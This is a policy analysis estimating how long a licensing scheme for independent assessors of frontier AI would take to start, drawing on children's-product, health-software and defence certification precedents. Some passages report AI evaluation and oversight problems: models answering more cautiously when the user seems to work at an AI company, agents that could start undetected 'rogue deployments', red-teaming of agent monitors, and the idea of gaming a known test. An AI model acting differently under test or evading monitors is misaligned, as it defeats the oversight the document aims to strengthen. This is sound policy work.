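The Commission's original idea resembles the FRONTIER Act's floating deadline for hiring an IVO, but it has a final date, which the American bill lacks. With a final date, a duty that depends on somebody else's work will eventually start even if that work is unfinished, and officials have a reason to prepare for it.

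### Which delays would carry over to frontier AI

**Late rules** caused the longest delay in the Pentagon's programme. Four years passed between the announcement of the redesign and the first contracts that used it. Frontier AI has only a few developers, but that wouldn't make officials write rules or answer public comments much faster. It would remove one problem, because the Pentagon had to redesign its programme largely for small businesses, and a $118,000 assessment would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on AI. However, large developers can afford to fight each draft of the rules, and officials would find it harder to ignore one company out of five than one contractor out of 80,000.

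**Late standards** barely affected the Pentagon's assessors after the redesign, since NIST had already written the 110 requirements and an assessor could mark each one as met or not met. But NIST published a new version in May 2024, and the Pentagon was still using the old one in 2026. The Cyber AB and its training body told GAO that updating the training and exams could take up to a year after the rules were final. Frontier AI would have more trouble with late standards than either of the older markets, because it has no agreed limit for an adequacy assessment and several new models can come out in a year. The AI Act is the closest comparison, and its standards were late even though the Commission had asked for them before the Act was passed.

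Slow approval matters less when a market needs few assessors. The Pentagon might have needed thousands, and the EU needed dozens of notified bodies with expertise in everything from bandages to pacemakers. Five frontier AI developers could manage with perhaps four or five assessors, so the time to approve the first few matters most. Those approvals took about 14 months in Europe, counted from when applications opened, and about 18 months in the Pentagon's programme, counted from the founding of the accreditation body. Frontier AI could easily take as long, because the licensing office and most of the applicants would be new, but there would not be a long queue behind them.

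**A shortage of experts** would be a worse problem for frontier AI, even though it needs fewer people. The Pentagon's programme certified 633 assessors by drawing on the large profession that already secured and audited ordinary computer systems. Even its lead assessors needed only five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing or assessment, which thousands of people have. The levy worked out earlier would pay for about 70 frontier specialists, but many people with the right skills already work for the developers. Training courses can't quickly replace experience with the strongest models, and most of that experience is available only inside those companies.

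Buyers who waited were a major cause of delay in both defence cybersecurity and medical devices. This is the easiest cause to fix in frontier AI, which has only five buyers. An official can call each company and ask whether it has signed a contract, which nobody could do with 80,000 defence contractors. The companies can also afford to start early. But they would still have a reason to wait if they expected the government to postpone the deadline, as happened with defence contractors and device manufacturers. If the deadline has to move, the best approach, suggested by the EU's 2023 extension for medical devices, is to give extra time only to developers that have already applied to an assessor, handed over their documents and signed a contract.

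## Quicker starts: children's products and health records software

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2008 and the Department of Health and Human Services in 2010 each had its first approved private tester about ten weeks after publishing the rules for approval. Both agencies saved time by using existing standards and testers. CPSC also put off most of its supervision of laboratories, and it took years to catch up on some of it.

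### Laboratories that already had accreditation

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law on 14 August 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint. It requires makers and importers of products for children aged 12 or under to send samples to an approved laboratory and, based on the results, certify that the products meet the safety rules. Congress gave CPSC 30 days to publish the first requirements for laboratories, although the agency had never accredited one.

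*Accreditation Requirements for Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Martin, 2008) outlined for the commissioners a shortcut that CPSC staff had worked out. CPSC would accept any independent laboratory already accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, as long as the accreditation covered the rule in question. The accreditation had to come from one of more than 60 accreditors around the world that check each other's work. The laboratory would upload its certificate, and CPSC staff would check the documents and add the laboratory to a public list without having to visit it first.

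If a manufacturer owned 10% or more of a laboratory that tested its products, the laboratory also had to show how it trained employees to report pressure confidentially to CPSC, and the commissioners voted on its application. Government laboratories had to meet separate conditions on independence.

Congress also exempted the requirements from the usual public comment process. CPSC's *Third Party Testing for Certain Children's Products* (2008), which covered lead paint, came out on 22 September, 39 days after the Act, and took effect the same day. The agency asked for comments afterwards. A British laboratory had CPSC approval by 2 December, according to Leather International's *BLC receive CPSC approval for lead testing* (2008). Testing became compulsory for products made after 21 December, a little over four months after the Act.

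CPSC also accepted some tests done before it had approved the laboratory. A test for lead paint counted if it took place on or after 16 May 2008, the laboratory already had the right accreditation at the time, and CPSC approved the laboratory by 26 November. The staff hoped this would prevent a backlog. This rule didn't apply to manufacturers' own laboratories, because nobody had checked their safeguards against pressure when the tests were done.

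A licensing office for AI assessors could copy this. If Tern, the imaginary assessor, examined Larch's model in March and got its licence in June, the March assessment could count, provided Tern was independent of Larch and Larch hadn't changed the model since. Developers would have a reason to hire assessors before any licences existed, and officials could review an assessor's completed work when judging its application.

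CPSC staff reviewed more than 980 applications from laboratories in the 2009 fiscal year, after planning for 400, according to CPSC's *2009 Performance and Accountability Report* (2009). They could handle so many because they were mostly checking documents. By contrast, two officials would need more than a year to watch eight AI assessors at work, according to the earlier estimate.

### One hazard at a time

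The Act gave CPSC a separate deadline for each group of safety rules, starting with lead paint. That was an easy place to begin, because the agency already banned paint with more than 0.06% lead. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2009), a notice on the timetable, lists the first six sets of requirements:

| Subject | Requirements for laboratories published | Days after the Act | Testing compulsory for products made after |
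|---|---|---|---|
| Lead paint | 22 September 2008 | 39 | 21 December 2008 |
| Cribs and pacifiers | 22 October 2008 | 69 | 20 January 2009 |
| Small parts | 17 November 2008 | 95 | 15 February 2009 |
| Lead in metal jewellery | 22 December 2008 | 130 | 23 March 2009 |
| Bicycle helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks | 2 September 2009 | 384 | 10 February 2010 |
| Bicycles | 2 September 2009 | 384 | 17 May 2010 at the earliest |
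| Lead content of other children's products | 29 October 2009 | 441 | 31 December 2011, after two extensions |

The first four sets came out within about four months, and then more than eight months passed before the next. In February 2011, 30 months after the Act, CPSC still hadn't published requirements for laboratories that test toys against the general toy standard or for phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic.

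### Suspending the rest

In February 2009 CPSC suspended enforcement of most of the new testing and certification requirements for a year, but kept those for the first four subjects in the table in force. CPSC's *Notice of Stay of Enforcement of Testing and Certification Requirements* (2009) describes an agency that couldn't keep up. It had issued 14 proposed and final rules in six months on the previous year's budget, and thousands of companies were writing to ask what they had to do, for instance whether to test a finished toy or its parts, and whether to test materials that could not contain lead.

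CPSC's chemists were still validating a way to measure lead in plastics. The agency also hadn't said which laboratories could test against the toy standard, so a company might pay for a test and then have to pay again if CPSC rejected the laboratory. That would have hurt small firms most, and about 81% of American toy makers had fewer than 20 employees.

Unclear rules caused most of this, but there was also a shortage of bicycle testers. In December 2009, more than 90 days after publishing the requirements, CPSC found that still too few laboratories could test bicycles. The Act let the agency extend a deadline by up to 60 days if too few laboratories had approval. CPSC instead suspended enforcement for bicycles until at least 17 May 2010, about five and a half months after testing should have begun. Officials could likewise decline to enforce an AI law if its waiver is very short.

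Testing for lead content took longest to start because CPSC first wanted to settle what counted as a children's product and let manufacturers rely on tests of components. It extended the suspension to February 2011, and CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011) extended it again to the end of that year. Testing started about four months after the 2008 Act for lead paint and 40 months after it for lead content.

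The suspension did less damage than it might have, because the safety limits stayed in force. A toy with too much phthalate was illegal whether or not anyone had tested it, and many retailers demanded outside tests anyway. If officials suspended the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act, developers would still have to follow their own frameworks, but they would have no agreed limit on risk to meet.

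### The supervision that CPSC put off

CPSC's inspector general reviewed the programme after it had been running for a few years and went back in 2012. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2012) says the agency did "a remarkable job" of building the programme from nothing, but also lists what the original review found missing:

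- CPSC had no written procedure for auditing laboratories after approving them, or for withdrawing an approval.
- Seven laboratories on its books had certificates past their expiry date, and 16 had certificates with no date at all.
- Seven of 11 applications from laboratories with ties to manufacturers lacked the telephone list that employees were supposed to use to report pressure.
- CPSC relied almost entirely on the outside accreditors to establish whether a laboratory was fit for the work.

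The Act required rules on auditing laboratories by June 2009. CPSC issued the final version in May 2012, nearly three years late, and staff told the inspector general that they had given the job a low priority. CPSC issued a general rule for approved laboratories, *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013), in March 2013, four and a half years after the first requirements.

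CPSC disputed the point about expired certificates, arguing that a laboratory keeps its accreditation until the accreditor suspends or withdraws it, whatever date is on the certificate. That is reasonable if the agency hears about suspensions. But in January 2026 it removed four Chinese laboratories from the programme, including one whose accreditation had been suspended and another that had lost its accreditation, and neither had told the agency (CPSC 2026). A third had lost its accreditation after investigators found falsified test reports.

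Finding only four bad laboratories out of about 700 is weak evidence that the rest are sound, because CPSC hasn't looked hard for more. GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026) found that 19 of the agency's 21 investigations of laboratories since 2014 had started with information from outsiders. CPSC keeps data on products that break the rules, but hadn't regularly used it to look for suspicious patterns among independent and government laboratories, which make up 95% of the total. Officials blamed a lack of resources. They gave the same reason for never having done the review of the lead limits that the Act requires every five years.

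Borrowed accreditation let CPSC start quickly, but the agency then did too little checking of its own. Doing the same would be riskier for a frontier AI office, because it couldn't rely on a network of experienced accreditors to do the checking.

### A temporary programme for health records

In February 2009 Congress offered doctors and hospitals extra payments for using certified electronic health records. The first recipients would become eligible in October 2010, so the health department needed certified software on the market by then. It published the criteria for the software in January 2010 and proposed two certification programmes in March, as Healthcare Innovation's *ONC issues final rule to establish temporary certification program for EHR technology* recounts. A temporary programme would approve certifiers quickly, and a permanent one would replace it.

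| Date | Step | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2009 | Congress's offer becomes law | 0 |
| 13 January 2010 | Criteria for the software published | 11 |
| 10 March 2010 | Both programmes proposed | 13 |
| 24 June 2010 | Temporary programme's final rule; applications open | 16 |
| 30 August 2010 | First two certifiers approved | 18 |
| 1 October 2010 | One certifier announces 33 certified products | 19 |
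| 7 January 2011 | Permanent programme's final rule | 23 |
| 31 December 2011 | Planned end of the temporary programme | 34 |
| 4 October 2012 | Permanent programme takes over | 44 |

The first certifiers, CCHIT and Drummond Group, got their approval 67 days after the rule, and CCHIT announced its 33 products 99 days after the rule. But the process had begun in February 2009, 18 months before the first approval, and most of that time was spent on the criteria and the rule.

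Splitting the programme in two saved more than six months, because the department could approve certifiers before it finished the permanent rule. The temporary programme also had lighter requirements. Applicants audited themselves against the international standards for certifiers and laboratories, and took an exam on the criteria. The permanent programme replaced the self-audit with outside accreditation, which was separate for testing and for certification.

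CCHIT had been certifying health records software since 2006, but the department made it apply like everyone else. Health Data Management's *Temporary EHR Certification Rule Out* reports that the department also refused to recognise the certificates CCHIT had already issued. This was stricter than CPSC's treatment of earlier tests, but the two decisions are consistent because the lead-paint limit hadn't changed since those tests, whereas the software criteria were new.

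The handover came nine months late because the department had decided to combine it with a new edition of the criteria. The temporary certifiers, who had the weaker form of approval, worked longer than planned, but there was no period without certifiers.

### The eClinicalWorks settlement

In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the biggest American sellers of health records software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had cheated in certification. One test checked whether the software could find the standard codes for prescription drugs. According to the department, eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software instead of connecting the software to a full drug database. The department also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans and sometimes failed to warn of dangerous drug combinations.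 The company did not admit wrongdoing.

The certifier could have exposed the trick by testing a seventeenth drug. A test with known questions was cheap to run and treated every company the same, but it showed only that the software could answer those questions. A technician who had worked for New York City brought the case, so here too the information came from outside the certification system.

The drug-code test belonged to the permanent programme, so the case doesn't show that temporary approval led to worse testing. Certifiers with full accreditation can still run a weak test. An AI developer could exploit a weak test in much the same way by training a model to refuse the exact questions an assessor is known to use. Tern would have to write new questions for each assessment and keep them from Larch until the test.

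### Which conditions frontier AI can meet

Both agencies had testers who were already in business. CPSC's laboratories had been testing products for manufacturers and retailers for years, and the accounting oversight board's auditors were also already practicing. Frontier AI has only a few specialist evaluators. Accepting existing accreditation would let large accounting firms start compliance audits quickly, but it would do almost nothing for adequacy assessments, because there are too few assessors to approve. Even CPSC, which received hundreds of applications, ran short of laboratories to test bicycles.

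Frontier AI is just as weak on **an existing standard**. CPSC had ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratories and a numerical limit for lead in paint. *Revision to Notice of Requirements* (Chao and Kim, 2011) reports that CPSC's 2008 requirements named no test method, and proposes adding some. CPSC could manage without one at first because chemists had established ways to measure lead in paint. AI assessors have no such common practice. An accreditor could use ISO/IEC 17025 to confirm that Tern runs a particular test carefully, but somebody would first have to write the test down and decide what counts as a pass.

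**A narrow first scope** is much easier to copy. The first licences could cover one job, such as repeating a developer's biological-weapons tests and attacking the safeguards for a set number of hours. A small team could do that, and officials could examine applicants without waiting for standards on other risks. The danger is that the harder subjects are put off indefinitely. CPSC had separate deadlines for its subjects and still took ten times as long over lead content as over lead paint. A law that starts narrow should set a date for each later subject, and the first reports should state which risks the assessor didn't examine, since buyers may otherwise assume that a pass on the biological-weapons tests covers every risk.

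Both programmes were helped by having customers with a reason to buy, and frontier AI could have them too. Toy companies couldn't legally sell products without the required tests, at least where the testing requirements were still in force. Software companies sought certification because they wanted customers who could claim the federal payments. A federal requirement on five large developers would create a comparable incentive, whereas California's voluntary scheme offers almost none.

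**Temporary approval with an end date** needs only a few lines in a law. The date matters because once a shortcut works, everyone is comfortable with it. The health department had its permanent rule ready within seven months of the temporary one, and every certifier that wanted to continue then had to get outside accreditation. CPSC's quick method of approving laboratories had no end date, and the agency still relies on outside accreditors 18 years later.

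## Estimating the timetable for frontier AI

Under a federal law licensing assessors for frontier AI, it would probably take about three years to get every covered developer through a first proper assessment. It could take less than one year if every stage went well, and almost seven if every stage went badly. These totals are sums of estimates for each stage, some of which come from older certification schemes and some of which are only judgement. The totals also depend on how many people can already do the work.

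### Who assesses frontier models now

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has published some of the most ambitious assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge, but couldn't have made them very robust. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) that METR published, METR's staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

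METR has since put people inside a developer's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to get the kind of access employees have, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

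METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it says those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

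Most of the other specialists focus on particular risks. Brundage and colleagues name Apollo Research, which has tested models in pilots with developers; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Irregular, which evaluates security. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether people can get past a model's safeguards. AVERI, where Brundage works, led the work on the AI Assurance Levels.

Larger firms are entering the market too. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as well as SecureBio, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Accounting firms have audited online platforms under EU law, and certification firms such as BSI check AI management systems. These firms have many auditors, but probably few who have attacked a frontier model's safeguards.

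Nobody seems to have counted the people who could carry out official assessments. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for at least quarterly public reports on the total. The known teams are small. METR had six people at Anthropic, and three people worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. In another project, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

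### The claim that the ecosystem is "virtually non-existent"

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that became California's registry law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813. The groups said the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for such complex work.

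The phrase is wrong as a description of frontier AI in late 2026. METR has worked inside four of the leading companies, and several other organisations have clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a "robust ecosystem" of safety and benchmarking groups.

The complaint about standards is much stronger. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, wrote in January that frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not exist yet. Assessors rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days.

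The Assembly committee sensibly concluded from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards they should use, and how to keep them independent and accountable. That is a reason to start building the framework before the market matures, because the market may never mature without it.

Independence requirements could shrink the supply of evaluators. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the top developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. A strict rule on personal ties could exclude some of the few people with relevant experience.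 NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that demand for qualified, rigorously independent evaluators could exceed supply.

### How far the present supply would stretch

A simple sum gives the share of the available experts' time that a scheme would use:

**developers × assessments a year × expert-days per assessment ÷ expert-days available a year**

The estimate of expert-days starts from METR's work at Anthropic. There were 15 working days between the announcement and the report, so six people working full-time would have spent 6 × 15 = 90 expert-days. The true figure could be higher if some of the work started before the announcement, or lower if the six had other jobs.

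Those 90 expert-days covered only one risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed compulsory testing for four: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Covering all four at the same depth would take 360 expert-days. A deeper assessment of the whole company would take 800 expert-days if ten people worked 20 days a month for four months.

The supply is harder to estimate. The table below assumes that 40 people outside the developers and government could lead or do this work to a good standard. That number is a guess. If each spends 150 days on official assessments and the rest on training and building tests, they provide 6,000 expert-days a year. The table also assumes two assessments of each developer a year, because the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to report at least every six months.

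| Depth of each assessment | Expert-days each | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk | 90 | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| Four risks | 360 | 36% | 60% | 120% |
| Whole company in depth | 800 | 80% | 133% | 267% |

A figure above 100% means some developers have to wait or accept a shallower check. On these assumptions, the present supply could cover four risks at five developers but couldn't assess all five developers in depth. Assessing every quarterly release instead of reporting twice a year would double all the percentages. A conflict-of-interest rule that excluded half of the 40 people would also double them, and even the four-risk assessments of five developers would then need 120% of the supply.

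The total also hides shortages of particular skills. If only five of the 40 are biologists, they can provide 750 expert-days a year, but assessing biological risks at five developers twice a year would take 900. The biology work would fall behind even though the table shows spare capacity. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, such shortages will be common.

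### Stages that can overlap and stages that must wait

The estimate below is for a law like the FRONTIER Act, with a new licensing office and adequacy assessments of five very large developers by licensed IVOs. It covers the time from enactment until the last of the five developers has its first report.

Experts can write the standards while officials write the licensing rules. Assessors can recruit people and secure their computers during both stages, provided somebody pays them. The other stages have to happen in order. Officials can't approve an applicant until the rules specify what it must show, and a developer can't hire a licensed IVO until one exists. Fieldwork then requires a contract and access, and the report follows the fieldwork.

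All durations are in months. Applications and their review share a row because the older schemes' dates usually cover both.

| Stage | Short | Middle | Long | Source of the short, middle and long figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing the office | 1 | 3 | 9 | Judgement; appointment of the first PCAOB board; the SEC's declaration that the PCAOB was ready |
| Licensing rules | 5 | 13 | 35 | The FRONTIER Act's 180 days, less the month above; the 16 months from the health records law to its temporary rule, less the three above; the Pentagon's time from redesign to final rule |
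| Standards, alongside the rules | 6 | 12 | 30 | The FRONTIER Act's deadline for minimum requirements for frameworks; judgement; the AI Act's standards, still unfinished after 30 months |
| Applications and review, to the first licences | 2 | 8 | 18 | Children's products and health records; judgement; the Pentagon's first assessor |
| Hiring and security at assessors, alongside the stages above | 3 | 9 | 18 | All judgement |
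| Contracts and access | 1 | 6 | 12 | Anthropic's arrangement with METR; Anthropic's proposed legal deadline for engaging an evaluator; the FRONTIER Act's deadline after the first licence |
| First fieldwork | 1 | 4 | 6 | METR's work at Anthropic; judgement; the FRONTIER Act's longest interval between reports |
| First reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | The FRONTIER Act's 30 days for publishing a compliance audit; judgement; judgement |
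| **Total for the longest chain** | **11** | **36** | **83** | Standards and hiring add nothing, because they finish while other stages are still running |

If the law took effect on 1 March 2027, the last first report would arrive in February 2028, March 2030 or February 2034.

The estimate of eight months for the first licences is roughly halfway between the ten weeks that the quick schemes needed and the 14 months it took to designate Europe's first medical device certifier under the new rules. On the figures used earlier, two officials could watch one applicant carry out two assessments in 30 working days. The rest of the eight months would be for reading documents, running tests with planted faults and letting applicants correct their mistakes.

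The one month for contracts and access comes from a real but favorable case. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators in, and 33 days later Anthropic announced that METR had started. But Anthropic wanted the evaluators there and had already worked with METR for about a year. A reluctant developer dealing with an unfamiliar assessor would argue over what the assessor could see and publish.

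METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports two to three months after the month of each report, and that time included both analysis and writing. The middle estimates allow longer, six months for fieldwork and reporting together, because a full adequacy assessment would be broader than those reviews. Lawyers would also probably examine every draft, since an IVO's findings could lead to an emergency order against a model.

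The short and long totals are both unlikely, because every stage on the chain would have to go well, or every stage badly. Project planners often estimate the average length of a stage as (short + 4 × middle + long) ÷ 6. For the six stages on the longest chain, these averages add up to about 40 months. That is slightly more than the middle total, because the licensing rules could run over by much more than they could finish early. The formula doesn't allow for delays that share a cause. For example, an understaffed office might write its rules late and then review applications slowly, which would make the long total more plausible.

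The totals also assume that assessors can take on all five developers at once. If they could take only two at a time, they would need three rounds of fieldwork and reporting. At six months a round, the middle total would rise from 36 months to 48. The 11-month total would allow only a much shallower check than the others, since one month of fieldwork by a team like METR's covers about one risk.

### Which legal dates look achievable

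| Deadline | Time allowed | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's criteria for IVOs | About 16 months from signature | Probably |
| California's registry of auditors | About 28 months from signature | Yes, easily |
| FRONTIER Act's licensing rules | 180 days from enactment | Unlikely, unless officials start early |
| FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a compliance auditor | One year from enactment | Yes |
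| FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO | One year from the first licence | Only if there are enough IVOs |

California's 16 months matches the middle estimate for staffing an office and writing its rules, and California already has the agency. The Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that seven commissioners could not master safety standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The objection was fair, but the final law dropped the commission and requires the agency to say how it will judge assessors, which is easier than writing a safety standard for every use of AI. Designating the first IVO would take another eight months by the middle estimate, or until September 2028 if the agency finishes the criteria at the deadline.

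The registry should be easy to set up because the agency doesn't examine the auditors who register. It mainly needs a form, a website and people to handle complaints, and 28 months is more than enough time for that.

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline is much harder to meet. The health department took 106 days just to turn its proposed temporary programme for health records into a final rule. At that pace, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 74 days after enactment to take office, find staff and write proposals for three sets of rules. CPSC needed only 39 days for its first laboratory requirements, but it already had staff and an exemption from public comment, and the bill provides neither.

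Developers should be able to hire a compliance auditor within a year because the deadline requires only a signed contract. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the work. But if the companies keep them, the biggest developers will already have auditors, whom they could keep using under the law if those auditors meet its requirements. Smaller developers could turn to accounting firms.

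The first few developers could realistically hire an IVO within the one-year deadline, but all five could do so only if more assessors got licences soon after the first. The Under Secretary could help by examining several applicants together and issuing their licences on the same day, as the health department did with its first two certifiers.

### Ways to shorten the chain

Writing the rules faster would save the most time. Officials could draft a narrow, temporary licensing rule while Congress was still debating the bill. If the rule came out six months after enactment instead of 16, the first reports would arrive ten months sooner. Officials could also license assessors against a draft standard, so a delay in the final standard wouldn't hold up the first licences.

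Standard contracts would also help shorten the timetable. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and assessors usually negotiate confidential terms case by case. If the licensing office published a contract covering access, confidentiality and redactions before it issued the first licence, the contracts stage might take two months instead of six. Companies hiring auditors now could try out the wording.

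Faster hiring would do little to shorten the middle total, because assessors can recruit while they wait for licences, but it would let more developers get a full assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to work on audits part-time and pairing large professional firms with specialists. The FRONTIER Act would allow such partnerships, though the IVO would remain fully responsible for its subcontractors' work, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

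Assessors' own use of AI could make an even bigger difference to capacity. AI agents already did much of the reading in METR's Hugging Face inquiry. Chiodo complains that auditors who get a million documents can do no more than auditors who get nothing, and that they mainly need access to people. AI agents can now search that many documents, which weakens his first point. But an assessor still has to interview the engineers to learn which documents matter and what nobody wrote down.

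If AI halved the expert-days needed for an in-depth assessment, from 800 to 400, five developers would need 67% of the supply instead of 133%. The current 40 people could then assess all five in depth. The timetable would shrink much less, because cutting fieldwork from four months to two would save only two months out of 36.

Assessors can safely hand only some of their work to AI agents. They still have to check what the agents find, and more automated tests won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce reported that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

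AI could also help officials draft rules and sort public comments, but officials would still have to give people time to comment, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A temporary rule, standard contracts and faster fieldwork would cut the middle estimate of the total from 36 months to 20. Ten of the 16 months saved would come from the licensing rules, which only the government can write.

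## What can go wrong before assessors are ready

A three-year start-up lag is harder to accept for frontier AI than for medical devices because frontier AI changes faster. In 2026 the leading developers replaced their best models every few months and delegated a growing share of their own research to AI.

### How many models would go unchecked

Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least ten flagship models in the year to early December 2026. By 1 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* identifies Opus 4.8 as the flagship that Fable 5 replaced, and R&D World gives the date of Fable 5.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, the last in July, according to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) quotes. Since then, Anthropic has released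 at least one more flagship and OpenAI at least two. Ten is a minimum because the count excludes previews such as Mythos Preview and parallel releases such as Opus 5.

That makes five a year for each company. If five very large developers all kept up that pace, they would release 25 a year. Multiplying by the lag gives the coverage gap:

| Timetable | Lag | Flagship models released without an approved check |
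|---|---|---|
| Short | 11 months | 23 |
| Middle | 36 months | 75 |
| Long | 83 months | 173 |

The middle figure drops to 67 if the developers finish their first assessments two months apart instead of all in month 36. It drops to 48 if the other three developers release only two flagships a year. At the faster release pace, shortening the lag by a month reduces the gap by about two models.

These models wouldn't all be equally dangerous. Some would barely differ from the ones they replaced, but version numbers don't reliably show which. R&D World reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a difference far larger than the margin of error. The count also leaves out models that companies use only internally, and one of those did most of the damage in July 2026.

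### Companies that change during the lag

Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months. Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any part of the research.

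In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at a time working on its main internal platform. An automated check screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. An assessor who planned an audit in February would have asked mainly about people, such as who reviews code and who can stop a release. By August, the assessor would also have needed to know what the blocked actions were and how many similar ones the check missed.

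METR's outside estimate also suggests that AI is speeding up AI development, though the estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

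At twice the old pace of AI progress, a three-year lag would contain six years' worth. At 1.4 times it would contain about four, and at 1.1 times the acceleration would hardly matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

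### Tests that wear out

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test 15 months later. On the middle timetable, experts would finish the first standards about 15 months before licensed assessors began fieldwork. A test as short-lived as CORE-Bench could therefore become too easy to be useful before any IVO ran it officially.

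METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. It found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. That limit is likely to remain a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Over 36 months, the slower rate would multiply it by 35 and the faster one by 512. The second figure is not a forecast, but even a 35-fold increase would exceed what most tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

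Developers haven't settled what to measure either. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this number doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A standard that relied on pretraining loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

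Findings, like tests, go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came out in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models and didn't apply to Mythos Preview. METR's next review, on 5 November, judged the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in between. Both reviews usefully checked the company's reasoning, but neither could establish whether its newest models were safe.

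### A deadline with too few assessors

Suppose a law requires a check of every flagship model, but licensed assessors can check only ten a year and developers release 25. Officials could postpone the requirement, as the EU did for medical devices and high-risk AI. They could hold back unchecked models, but then the queue would grow by 15 a year. Or they could accept quicker checks.

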